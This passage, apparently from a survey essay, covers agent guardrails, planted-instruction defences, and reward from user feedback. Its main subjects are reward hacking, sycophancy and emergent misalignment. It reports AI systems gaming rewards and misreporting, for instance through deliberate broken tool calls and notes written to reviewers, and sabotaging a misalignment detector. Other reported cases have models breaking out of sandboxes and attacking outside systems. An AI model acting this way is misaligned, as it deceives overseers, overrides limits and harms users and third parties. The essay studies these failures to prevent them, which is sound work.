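| Rules chosen by the researchers | 63.8% |
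| Random files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 60.3% |
| Files for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Files for the right kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular files with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Files left in their original format | 56.9% |

Random rules did as well as chosen ones, so the content of the rules can't explain much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any structured set of instructions may make the model work more carefully.

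The gain is uncertain. None of the seven rule files was significantly better than no rules when tested individually. Zhang and colleagues rely on all seven beating the baseline, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. But all seven share the same 58 baseline runs, so a baseline score that was low by chance would make every rule file look better. In their next experiment, the agent solved an average of 60.3% of the same tasks without rules over three runs, and only two of the seven rule files beat that.

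To find out which rules mattered, Zhang and colleagues started with 18 rules and removed them one at a time, using 35 tasks. They counted a change of more than 5 percentage points as an effect. Removing any of three rules lowered the score, and all three were prohibitions: do not refactor unrelated code, do not install new dependencies, and do not modify unrelated files. Removing any of four others raised the score, and all four were positive instructions, such as following the existing code style or handling edge cases.

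Only the rule against refactoring had a statistically significant effect by itself. Removing it lowered the score by 20 points (p = 0.016). With 18 rules tested, we would expect about one result below 0.05 by chance, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this one wouldn't survive a strict correction for multiple tests. The neat split between prohibitions and instructions also disappears if we count only effects larger than 10 points.

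Other results conflict with this. The rule against new dependencies helped as part of the full set, but when the agent had only that rule, it failed 4 of 17 tasks it had previously solved, compared with 2 when it had no rules. With the full set of 18 rules, the agent scored 65.7% on 35 tasks, while runs without rules on the same tasks scored between 68.6% and 74.3%. The study gives a reasonable hypothesis about prohibitions for one model and one kind of task, but little reason yet to rewrite a rule file.

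Prohibitions may help because they rule out wasteful detours and otherwise leave a capable agent free to choose its approach, whereas an instruction to read the test files adds work to every task. But this benchmark rewards small, targeted fixes, which a rule against refactoring encourages. None of the scores in the table measures whether the agent did any harm.

### Invalid actions and harmful ones

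A check that blocks illegal chess moves or syntax errors tends to raise an agent's score, because those errors get in the way of the task. A harmful action, however, may be the quickest way to finish the task, and it often triggers no error. For example, a payment system may process a refund that company policy forbids. A loop like the one in AutoHarness learns from the errors its environment reports, so it could discover the rules of chess from rejected moves, but not the company's refund policy unless someone added a test for it.

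In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard that covers both kinds of action. They wrote rules for simulated customer-service agents in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and proved that the guard applies those rules correctly. The guarantee holds only if the guard sees accurate data and every consequential call passes through it. The guard also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote.

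The guard stopped 1,702 calls by agents running on five Qwen models. Of these, 551 were invalid, for instance because they named a tool the agent didn't have. The agent lacked authority for 572, such as changing an order without the customer's confirmation. Company policy ruled out 313 even with the customer's approval, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. Some calls had more than one fault. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that broke the rules, and with it they carried out none. The share of tasks they completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard simply blocked a call.

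The guard interfered with harmless tasks much more in a second set of tests, where it allowed agents to read a customer's records but never to change anything. Harmful requests succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on harmless tasks dropped from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on harmless tasks didn't change in telecom, where those tasks only required reading. How much a rule against harm interferes with legitimate work therefore depends largely on how often that work needs the forbidden action.

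### Guards that explain a block

Guardrails can reduce how much useful work an agent completes, partly because of how the agent responds to being blocked. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent and found that 55 of 300 runs lost harmless work that the agent could still have done. It concludes that the main remaining problem is that agents give up too early after a guardrail stops them.

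A guard can reduce this loss by explaining why it blocked a call. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, naming the broken rule and adding a hint raised task completion from 68.9% to 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no guard. Agents also repeated blocked calls less often. Four of the five models did better with an explanation than with a bare denial, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each task ran only once per setup, so some of these differences are probably noise.

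Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *ToolSafe*. They trained a guard model to inspect each tool call before the agent makes it. In one setup, the system ends the task when the guard detects danger. In the other, the agent receives the guard's analysis and can choose a different step. They tested the agents on ordinary tasks in which a third party had planted instructions in the material the agents had to read.

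| Agent's model | Response to danger | Planted instructions carried out | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| GPT-4o | End the task | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| GPT-4o | Give feedback | 1.16% | 42.78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guard | 17.59% | 42.57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | End the task | 1.05% | 36.46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Give feedback | 1.79% | 42.72% |

Feedback protected agents nearly as well as ending the task did, and it let them complete far more of what the user had asked for. With GPT-4o, the guarded agent completed more than the unguarded one. The planted instructions distracted the unguarded agent, while the guard brought the guarded agent back to its task, so this result probably doesn't mean that the guard makes an agent better at ordinary work. The comparison between feedback and ending the task is also imperfect, because the system that ended tasks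 used a separate filter on incoming text.

The content of the feedback also matters. In another test with Qwen2.5-14B, the agent carried out 7.00% of planted instructions when it received the guard's full analysis and 26.04% when it received only a safety rating. It also completed more of the user's tasks with the full analysis, 58.12% compared with 52.45%.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIAD, a system in which a guard checks an agent's plan. The guard is a language model trained on examples of three decisions: proceed, refuse or update the plan. An update decision comes with an explanation, and the guard then checks the revised plan. The system allows up to three updates, but one was enough in 93.4% of cases.

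Averaged over four agents and two kinds of planted instruction, the trained guard raised task completion from 28.5% to 68.6% and cut the success rate of the planted instructions from 74.4% to 10.4%. Before this training, the same guard model held that success rate to 5.5%, but agents using it completed only 26.4% of tasks. Training the guard to be useful therefore almost doubled the rate at which planted instructions succeeded. Most developers would probably accept this loss of protection in return for better performance, since the untrained guard prevents most of the work.

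Results for a single guard model can vary widely. When Sun and colleagues put ToolSafe's guard into TRIAD with a different agent, the agent refused 94.63% of the tasks that had instructions planted in tool results and completed 0.59%. The two teams also used different test settings, and each team's guard looks best in that team's tests.

Retries also make the guard's accuracy matter more. Suppose a guard misses 5% of unsafe plans, and an agent proposes three unsafe plans in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one plan gets through is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the guard ended the task at the first detection, the chance would be 5%. A fixed rule in code avoids this problem in the cases it covers, because it gives the same result however many times the agent tries.

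### Searching for rules under two goals

Developers can also automate the design of the guard. *SHE* (2026) formally defines the problem as keeping the model fixed and finding a scaffold *H* that improves a safety score *S*(*H*), subject to a constraint on a usefulness score *U*(*H*). Without the constraint, a scaffold that blocked everything would score highest on safety.

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for a separate scaffold for each model and type of work. Each scaffold consists of written policies for the models involved and code that can block or rewrite an action. A designer program proposes a scaffold, and the search tests it on harmless tasks, openly harmful requests and planted instructions. An analyser then works out what went wrong and passes the lessons to the designer. To save computing time, the search drops clearly poor candidates after a few tests.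 To summarise a result in one number, Li and colleagues subtract the rate of successful attacks from the rate of completed tasks.

They compared the result with three defences designed by experts. The figures are averages over five models, each working with files, finance and telecom.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful requests that succeeded | Planted instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
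| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| DRIFT | 77.1% | 49.3% | 35.2% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

Searching under both goals kept most of the usefulness and gave about as much protection as the strictest expert design. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because it had 15 scaffolds, each fitted to its setting, while each expert defence stayed the same across settings. The averages also hide at least one failure, with DeepSeek V4-Flash working on files, where 74.3% of harmful requests still succeeded, down from 94.3%.

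Some of the rules apply to combinations of actions. In one finance scaffold, the agent may sell an asset or pay an outside account, but once it has done one, the code blocks the other, because together they could drain the customer's account. This rule rarely interferes with legitimate work because most customers never need both actions. A ban on all payments would prevent the same harm but would also block many legitimate payments.

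A search can also produce rules that detect the test instead of the danger. A rule that blocks a file because of its name will pass every test that uses that name and fail as soon as the name changes. Li and colleagues therefore added an independent reviewer program that reads each proposed scaffold without seeing the test tasks and sends back any rule that a simple renaming or rewording would defeat. When they ran the search without the reviewer, the winning scaffolds did as well or better on the tasks used in the search, but scored 19.5 points lower on average on new tasks. Their code also contained more than twice as many rules tied to literal names and phrases from the benchmark. A verdict from a guard that relies on such rules is weak evidence of danger outside the benchmark, even though nobody has trained the model against that guard.

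### Rules that rarely matter on the benchmark

The search also deletes rules. In one telecom scaffold, a general safety policy lowered usefulness by 10 points and blocked no attacks beyond those that more specific checks already blocked, so the search removed it. Li and colleagues see such deletions as a strength because a few general checks can replace many patches, and their scaffolds still performed well on new tasks. But the search evaluates a rule only against the attacks it tries. A general policy might protect against a danger that none of the tests includes, and the search would count that benefit as zero.

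A search for scaffolds that perform well can miss a rare danger. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) searched for scaffolds using 50 examples for each type of task. If a danger comes up once in 1,000 tasks, there is about a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) that 50 random tasks won't include it. In that case, a rule against the danger can only lower the score, however bad the harm would be. If the rule makes the agent slightly slower or occasionally blocks a harmless action, a search for performance will tend to remove it.

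Mukherjee and Tanjim's safety score gives equal weight to refusing unsafe requests and helping with harmless ones. An earlier method that searched for accuracy alone produced scaffolds that scored 0.569, while their joint search for accuracy, safety and low cost reached 0.781. When they removed the safety instructions from the search program, the safety score fell to 0.716 but accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to put the instructions back.

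Trying to reduce token use also creates pressure to remove safety reminders. In their formula, saving 1,000 tokens is worth one percentage point of accuracy, so a 300-token safety reminder in each prompt lowers the score by the equivalent of 0.3 points. If the safety tests include no case where the reminder matters, deleting it can count as an improvement, even though the formula gives safety the same weight as accuracy.

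Protection can also fall without anyone deleting a rule. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied a coding agent that initially answered in one step, then spent 20 rounds improving its workflow for a standard programming test. The winning workflow made three independent attempts and combined them. On a separate test of requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The extra attempts alone may explain this drop. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of ending in a refusal, a workflow that refuses only when all three attempts do would refuse about 4.8% of the time.

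*HARDE* (2026) argues that general scaffold optimisers treat the scaffold as a single object and don't model how each part affects safety. A developer who tracked the parts could test each safety rule on cases written for it, even if those cases are rare in practice. Li and colleagues' system rejects any candidate that alters a component marked as unchangeable. A developer could put a rule in such a component to keep it out of the search if its value doesn't show up in the tests.

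Rare dangers are a problem even for a guard that learns from real use. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, turn users' reports of a guard's mistakes into written rules, while the guard model itself stays fixed. To avoid relying on a broad rule too soon, they count the cases that support it, *s*, and those that contradict it, *c*, and calculate a cautious estimate of its reliability:

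confidence = the lower δ-quantile of Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*).

The beta distribution describes how plausible each level of reliability is, given the counts. With δ at 5%, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions has a confidence of 0.22, and a rule with 20 supporting cases has 0.87. The guard uses a rule only if its confidence passes a threshold.

This keeps a single mistaken report from changing the guard's behaviour, and the method still worked when Kim and colleagues reversed 20% of the reports. But a broad rule against a rare disaster may also have only one supporting case. The method has separate thresholds for rules that allow an action and rules that refuse one, so a developer can let refusal rules take effect on less evidence, though the guard will then block more harmless requests.

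## Corrections turned into reward

LiSA uses people's complaints to rewrite a guard's rules without changing the model, while Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses them to retrain the model itself. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits a programmer's files and runs commands. The programmer can undo a bad edit or write back to complain. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns these reactions into reward.

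When a programmer undoes a model's change, the undo keeps a bad action from doing lasting harm, much as a safety filter does for a drone. Once each undo also lowers the reward, training favors changes that programmers undo less often. The model can achieve this by writing better code, but also by writing less code, or code whose faults go unnoticed for a month.

### A new model every five hours

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' interactions with the current version of Composer, converts their reactions into rewards and calculates how to change the model's weights. It then runs the updated model through tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing important has got worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so customers can get several new versions in a day.

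The speed means that nearly all the data comes from the model that Cursor is updating. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They prefer live use to simulation because a programmer can't be simulated as realistically as a computer.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results.

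| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are modest gains in usefulness, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The gains are also weak evidence about safety. According to Daily Dose of DS's reinforcement learning course, the rewards depend on signals such as whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up, so the first two rows largely measure what training targeted. A programmer who overlooks a security hole keeps the edit and doesn't complain. The figures also don't show how the model behaves when nobody reviews its work.

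### When doing nothing costs nothing

Cursor had already explained the arithmetic of such rewards for a simpler product. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept the suggestion or ignore it. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gave an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion is worth

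0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

on average, so the model does best by staying silent whenever *p* is below 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but it follows the same idea. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people otherwise worked as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had to ignore far fewer.

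Silence is a sensible free option for Tab. Composer had free options too, and they caused trouble.

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and some of its calls were invalid. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because that way it never received a negative reward.

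Cursor doesn't publish the reward values, but an invented example shows the incentive. Suppose a completed task earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, scored as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
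| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

If Cursor discards broken calls, a broken call has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt at any task where the model has less than an even chance of success. The model can learn to make broken calls without ever being rewarded for one. Failed attempts make it less likely to try the task, and because the probabilities of its options must add up to one, a broken call becomes more likely.

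Discarding these examples can also make a worse model look better. For example, a developer might test models on 50 easy tasks with a 90% chance of success and 50 hard ones with a 20% chance. A model that honestly attempts every task completes about 55 of the 100. A model that makes a broken call on every hard task completes only about 45, but the developer's records contain only the easy tasks and show a success rate of 90%.

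Cursor's fix was to count broken calls as negative examples. In the invented case, an attempt then beats a broken call whenever there is any chance of success. But the penalty has to be large enough. With a penalty of only 0.5, a broken call would still be the better choice for tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

Composer's other failure was learning to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A careful agent should ask before making a risky change, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so when it asked a question instead of making a risky edit, there was no code to penalise. Its editing rate began to fall, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to a quirk in the reward function that meant "the incentive never reverses".

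They don't say what the quirk was. The Tab reward wouldn't have this effect by itself, since a model still gains from any edit with more than a 25% chance of surviving. One reward that would gives 0 for an edit that survives and −1 for one that the user undoes. If an edit has probability *p* of surviving, its expected reward is then −(1 − *p*), which is less than the 0 the model gets for asking, unless the edit is certain to survive.

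A better reward would charge for the question and credit it with whatever it achieves. Let *c* be the cost to the user of answering, and *q* the edit's chance of surviving once the model has the answer. With Tab's values, editing immediately is worth *p* − 0.25 and asking first is worth *q* − 0.25 − *c*, so asking is better only if

*q* − *p* > *c*.

If *c* is 0.1, a question that raises the chance from 50% to 80% is worth asking, and one that raises it from 90% to 92% isn't.

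Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited files, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. Until the fix, a question from Composer had also stopped being a reliable sign that the request was unclear. Whether users are now better protected depends on where the editing rate settled, because too little correction leaves an agent that avoids hard work and too much would teach it to make risky changes without asking.

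### A hint in place of a penalty

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between user messages. People will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit, which makes their feedback clearer but rarer. The model must also infer which of its many steps caused the problem.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a more precise kind of correction. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor goes back to the message with the mistake and inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the same model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one. Cursor then trains the model towards those probabilities without the hint, for that message only. ThinkSafe taught refusals in a similar way.

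A hint leaves less room for evasion than a penalty because it specifies what the model should do instead. A penalty for invalid tool calls might teach the model to avoid tools, whereas a hint that lists the available tools points it towards the right one. But a person or program has to spot the mistake and write the hint, and the model can learn only what it would have done if given that hint.

The ordinary reward still applies to the whole task, so any incentive to cheat remains. For some training tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a project and asked Composer 2.5 to rebuild it, with the project's tests as the reward. The model sometimes recovered information from leftover files instead of working out the solution. Cursor caught this with monitoring programs. Cursor used hints for behaviours such as coding style and communication, but doesn't report how much the hints contributed to the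 finished model.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users with work to do will object, and each attempt becomes a bug report. This is convincing for broken tool calls, but not for faults that users like, since they are unlikely to object to them.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This eagerness to please is usually called sycophancy. It is a safety problem as well as an irritation, because people ask ChatGPT for advice about their mental health. Late on 27 April OpenAI added instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started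 withdrawing the update.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Other changes, involving memory and fresher data, may also have contributed, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

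A small change in the weight on approval can be enough to change which answer wins. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer leads by

0.3(1 − *w*) − 0.6*w* = 0.3 − 0.9*w*.

It wins narrowly at *w* = 0.30 and loses at *w* = 0.35. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

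OpenAI's review before release had a similar weakness. The A/B test suggested that users liked the new model, but training had just rewarded the model for being liked. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later admitted this was the wrong decision. It has since promised to let problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

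Meta published figures for a similar trade-off in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

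| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so the model learned to end chats. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta's chatbot learned to ask too few questions because of what its reward counted, just as Composer had learned to ask too many. The 28% increase in hearts was also tiny in absolute terms, because only about 0.1% of replies get one. It amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

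The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this bias. Safety scores still fell in both versions. Before anyone trained on it, the same reward model had predicted real users' responses well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and the change in hearts across ten versions of the chatbot.

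Rewarding a chatbot for user approval can even make harm look like improvement. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards for Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in simulated conversations. Choosing replies only to make users agree produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that a balanced mix of 26 signals did. Rewards of this kind also reduced signs of distress, but users wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

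### What else cheating teaches

Deliberately broken tool calls and needless goodbyes are examples of reward hacking, getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that most rewards stand in for something harder to measure. A passed test stands in for working code, and a good rating for a helpful conversation. Code that passes its tests but doesn't work is no use to a customer, so preventing reward hacking improves the product. Two studies by Anthropic suggest that preventing reward hacking can also prevent much more serious misbehaviour.

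In the first, from November 2025, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat, but also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and hid its aims from users, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. This spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

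RLHF made the model behave well in chat, but it stayed misaligned when it was programming. Changing the instructions during training worked better. The wider misbehaviour fell sharply when the prompt allowed cheating and rose when the prompt strictly forbade it. A plausible reason is that rewarding a model for cheating against orders also teaches it to ignore orders. Allowing cheating in the prompt, known as inoculation prompting, may make a model safer without improving its code, whereas removing the chance to cheat can improve both safety and code.

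The result doesn't always carry over to other models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) repeated the experiment with four open models and its own programming tasks. The models readily learned to cheat when their instructions described the available cheats, even though they were also told not to use them. Wider misalignment was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of the tests for that behaviour, but its overall misalignment score was only 12.8%. In one setting, the largest model became less misaligned after training.

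Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) summarises the second study. The researchers trained a model of Anthropic's Opus class on 80 of the company's real training environments, each consisting of a task and the program that scores it. Models had exploited each one, or reviewers had found it exploitable. The resulting model had a strong drive for high scores and was willing to cause harm to get them. In simulations it was prone to breaking out of its sandbox and attacking other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

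Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the exploitable environments caused the change, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, where such environments are a minority. Another language model simulated the results of every tool call, so behaviour on real systems might differ. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems, but it doesn't consider them the only cause.

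### Removing the motive or only the instance

When a developer catches a model cheating and blocks that particular cheat, this removes the motive to cheat only if honest work then earns at least as much reward as every alternative. Scoring broken tool calls as failures comes close to meeting that condition. Blocking a command usually doesn't, because the reward for reaching the same answer by another route is unchanged. Rogero reports that when developers of the Qwen models blocked some commands that agents were using to cheat, the agents tried others.

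Even a perfect fix to the reward doesn't undo what the model has already learned. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also gaming a safety measure, a reward meant to encourage honesty, by piling up disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training, then changed the environments and resumed.

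By Rogero's account, OpenAI handled a more serious case differently. Its models had been exploiting an internal software system for more than two months when a crash in July 2026 revealed it. The company revoked their access and patched the flaws they had used, but continued the training. Days later the models found another way to use the system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The patches had blocked the first exploit but had not removed the tendency that training had strengthened.

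Bad environments are hard to find at the scale of a large laboratory. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It returned the flagged environments to use only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

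A model may also have learned something more general than any single cheat. OpenAI's alignment blog calls a model "reward-seeking" if it infers what its grader rewards and acts on that. Rogero describes a test by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which what humans wanted conflicted with what the grader rewarded. The reasoning model o3 favoured what the grader rewarded, more strongly as training went on. A model like this could behave well in every repaired environment and still cheat wherever it infers that the grader is weak.

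Adding good examples can hide a fault in a similar way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful chat and code with undisclosed security holes. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for a code-like format. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless examples left the same kind of trigger. So did inoculation prompting, where even an instruction with the opposite meaning could set off the bad behaviour. Training on the model's own outputs reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

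These were small fine-tuning experiments on deliberately bad data, but their results are consistent with what happened to Anthropic's model, which behaved well in chat but misbehaved while programming. To find out whether a repair has changed the model's motive, a developer has to test it in conditions similar to those where it learned to cheat, and give it a way to cheat that it hasn't used before.

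## Training on a safety check versus keeping it for testing

An unfamiliar opportunity to cheat becomes a weaker test once developers reward the model for passing it.

A March 2025 essay on misalignment detectors gives a numerical example. Suppose a laboratory has a long list of training recipes, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that reliably tries to do what its developers intend. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

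One option is to save the test for the end. The laboratory picks a recipe at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the laboratory discards it and tries another recipe. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would pass as well, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in the form of odds:

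odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = (10/90) × (0.9/0.1) = 1.

Only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so the laboratory would have to train between five and six models, on average, to get one it could keep.

The other option is to penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. Suppose a small change to the weights can make any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while staying misaligned. Training will then tend to make that small change rather than the larger one needed for alignment. Nearly every model passes, the fraction in the formula falls to about 1, and the chance of alignment stays near 10%. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but the essay acknowledges that the 10% figure is a prediction about how training behaves.

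The essay compares the two options to two ways of finding a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Asking strangers to translate a sentence works well, but a poster offering the money to anyone who can translate that sentence doesn't, because people can look up the translation.

Saving the test for the end doesn't help much if the test is poor and good recipes are rare. If 1% of recipes work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, passing raises the odds of alignment from 1/99 to 2/99, or about a 2% chance. Passing each additional independent test of the same strength would double the odds again, so passing seven in total would bring the chance to 56%. But tests designed by the same people are likely to miss the same problems.

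The recipes may also share their faults. Suppose that either every recipe on the list works or none does, with a 10% chance that they all work. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If one model fails and the next passes, the chance is only 10%, because the two results cancel out. After five failures and a pass, it is about 1 in 59,000. In practice, the faults are probably partly shared and partly independent, so a developer who reports that a model passed should also report how many earlier models failed.

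### When training on the check could be worth it

A reply to the essay points out that almost any training objective contains rough signs of alignment. Preference labels, for example, partly reward honesty. Developers can't avoid training on such signs, so they have to choose which ones to hold back for testing.

In the reply's formula, training on a check can change both the odds that a model is aligned before the test and how much a pass raises those odds. Suppose rewarding the check raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but also makes every model pass. The test is now useless, but each model has a 60% chance of being aligned. This is higher than the 50% from holding the test back, and the laboratory doesn't have to discard any models. If the share had risen only to 30%, holding the test back would have been better.

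The share might rise partly because of timing. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake a good result, so rewarding it for passing the check at that stage could shape its values before it learns to fake them. If those values last, the benefit remains even after the check becomes easy to fool. Cost is another reason, because a company that can afford only one or two full training runs can't plan on discarding five.

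Training on some safety checks does harm. For instance, rewarding models for confessing few mistakes favours a model that hides its mistakes over an honest one with minor faults. Misaligned models might then pass the check more often than aligned ones, and developers would do better to ignore the result.

The reply shows that holding a check back isn't always the best choice, but it doesn't show that training on one usually raises the share of aligned models. After such training, every model would pass the check whether the true share was 60% or still 10%, so the laboratory would need a different check to tell. The reply recommends using good checks on throwaway training runs to learn which recipes to drop. This wastes fewer runs than drawing recipes at random, and it keeps the check out of the reward.

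### When a higher score means a worse answer

Researchers have most carefully measured the effect of training on a check in studies of reward models. Over-optimisation happens when training raises a model's score so far that the quality the score is meant to measure gets worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers to one prompt.

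| Answer | How often the model gives it | Acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks sound in ordinary use because it ranks A above B and the model almost never gives C. But a program could draw several answers from the model and keep the one with the highest reward.

| Answers drawn | Average reward | Average acceptability |
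|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The reward rises as the number of draws increases. At first the program mostly replaces B with A, and the answers improve. Later, C turns up more often, and the program picks it every time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same pattern in language models. Using human labellers would have taken a huge number of judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

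They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the small example. Reinforcement learning with PPO changes the model's weights. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

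Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain wears away. Both depend on the reward model. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 (*d* = 3) lowers the score to 0.75. Gao and colleagues worked out the form of this curve from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

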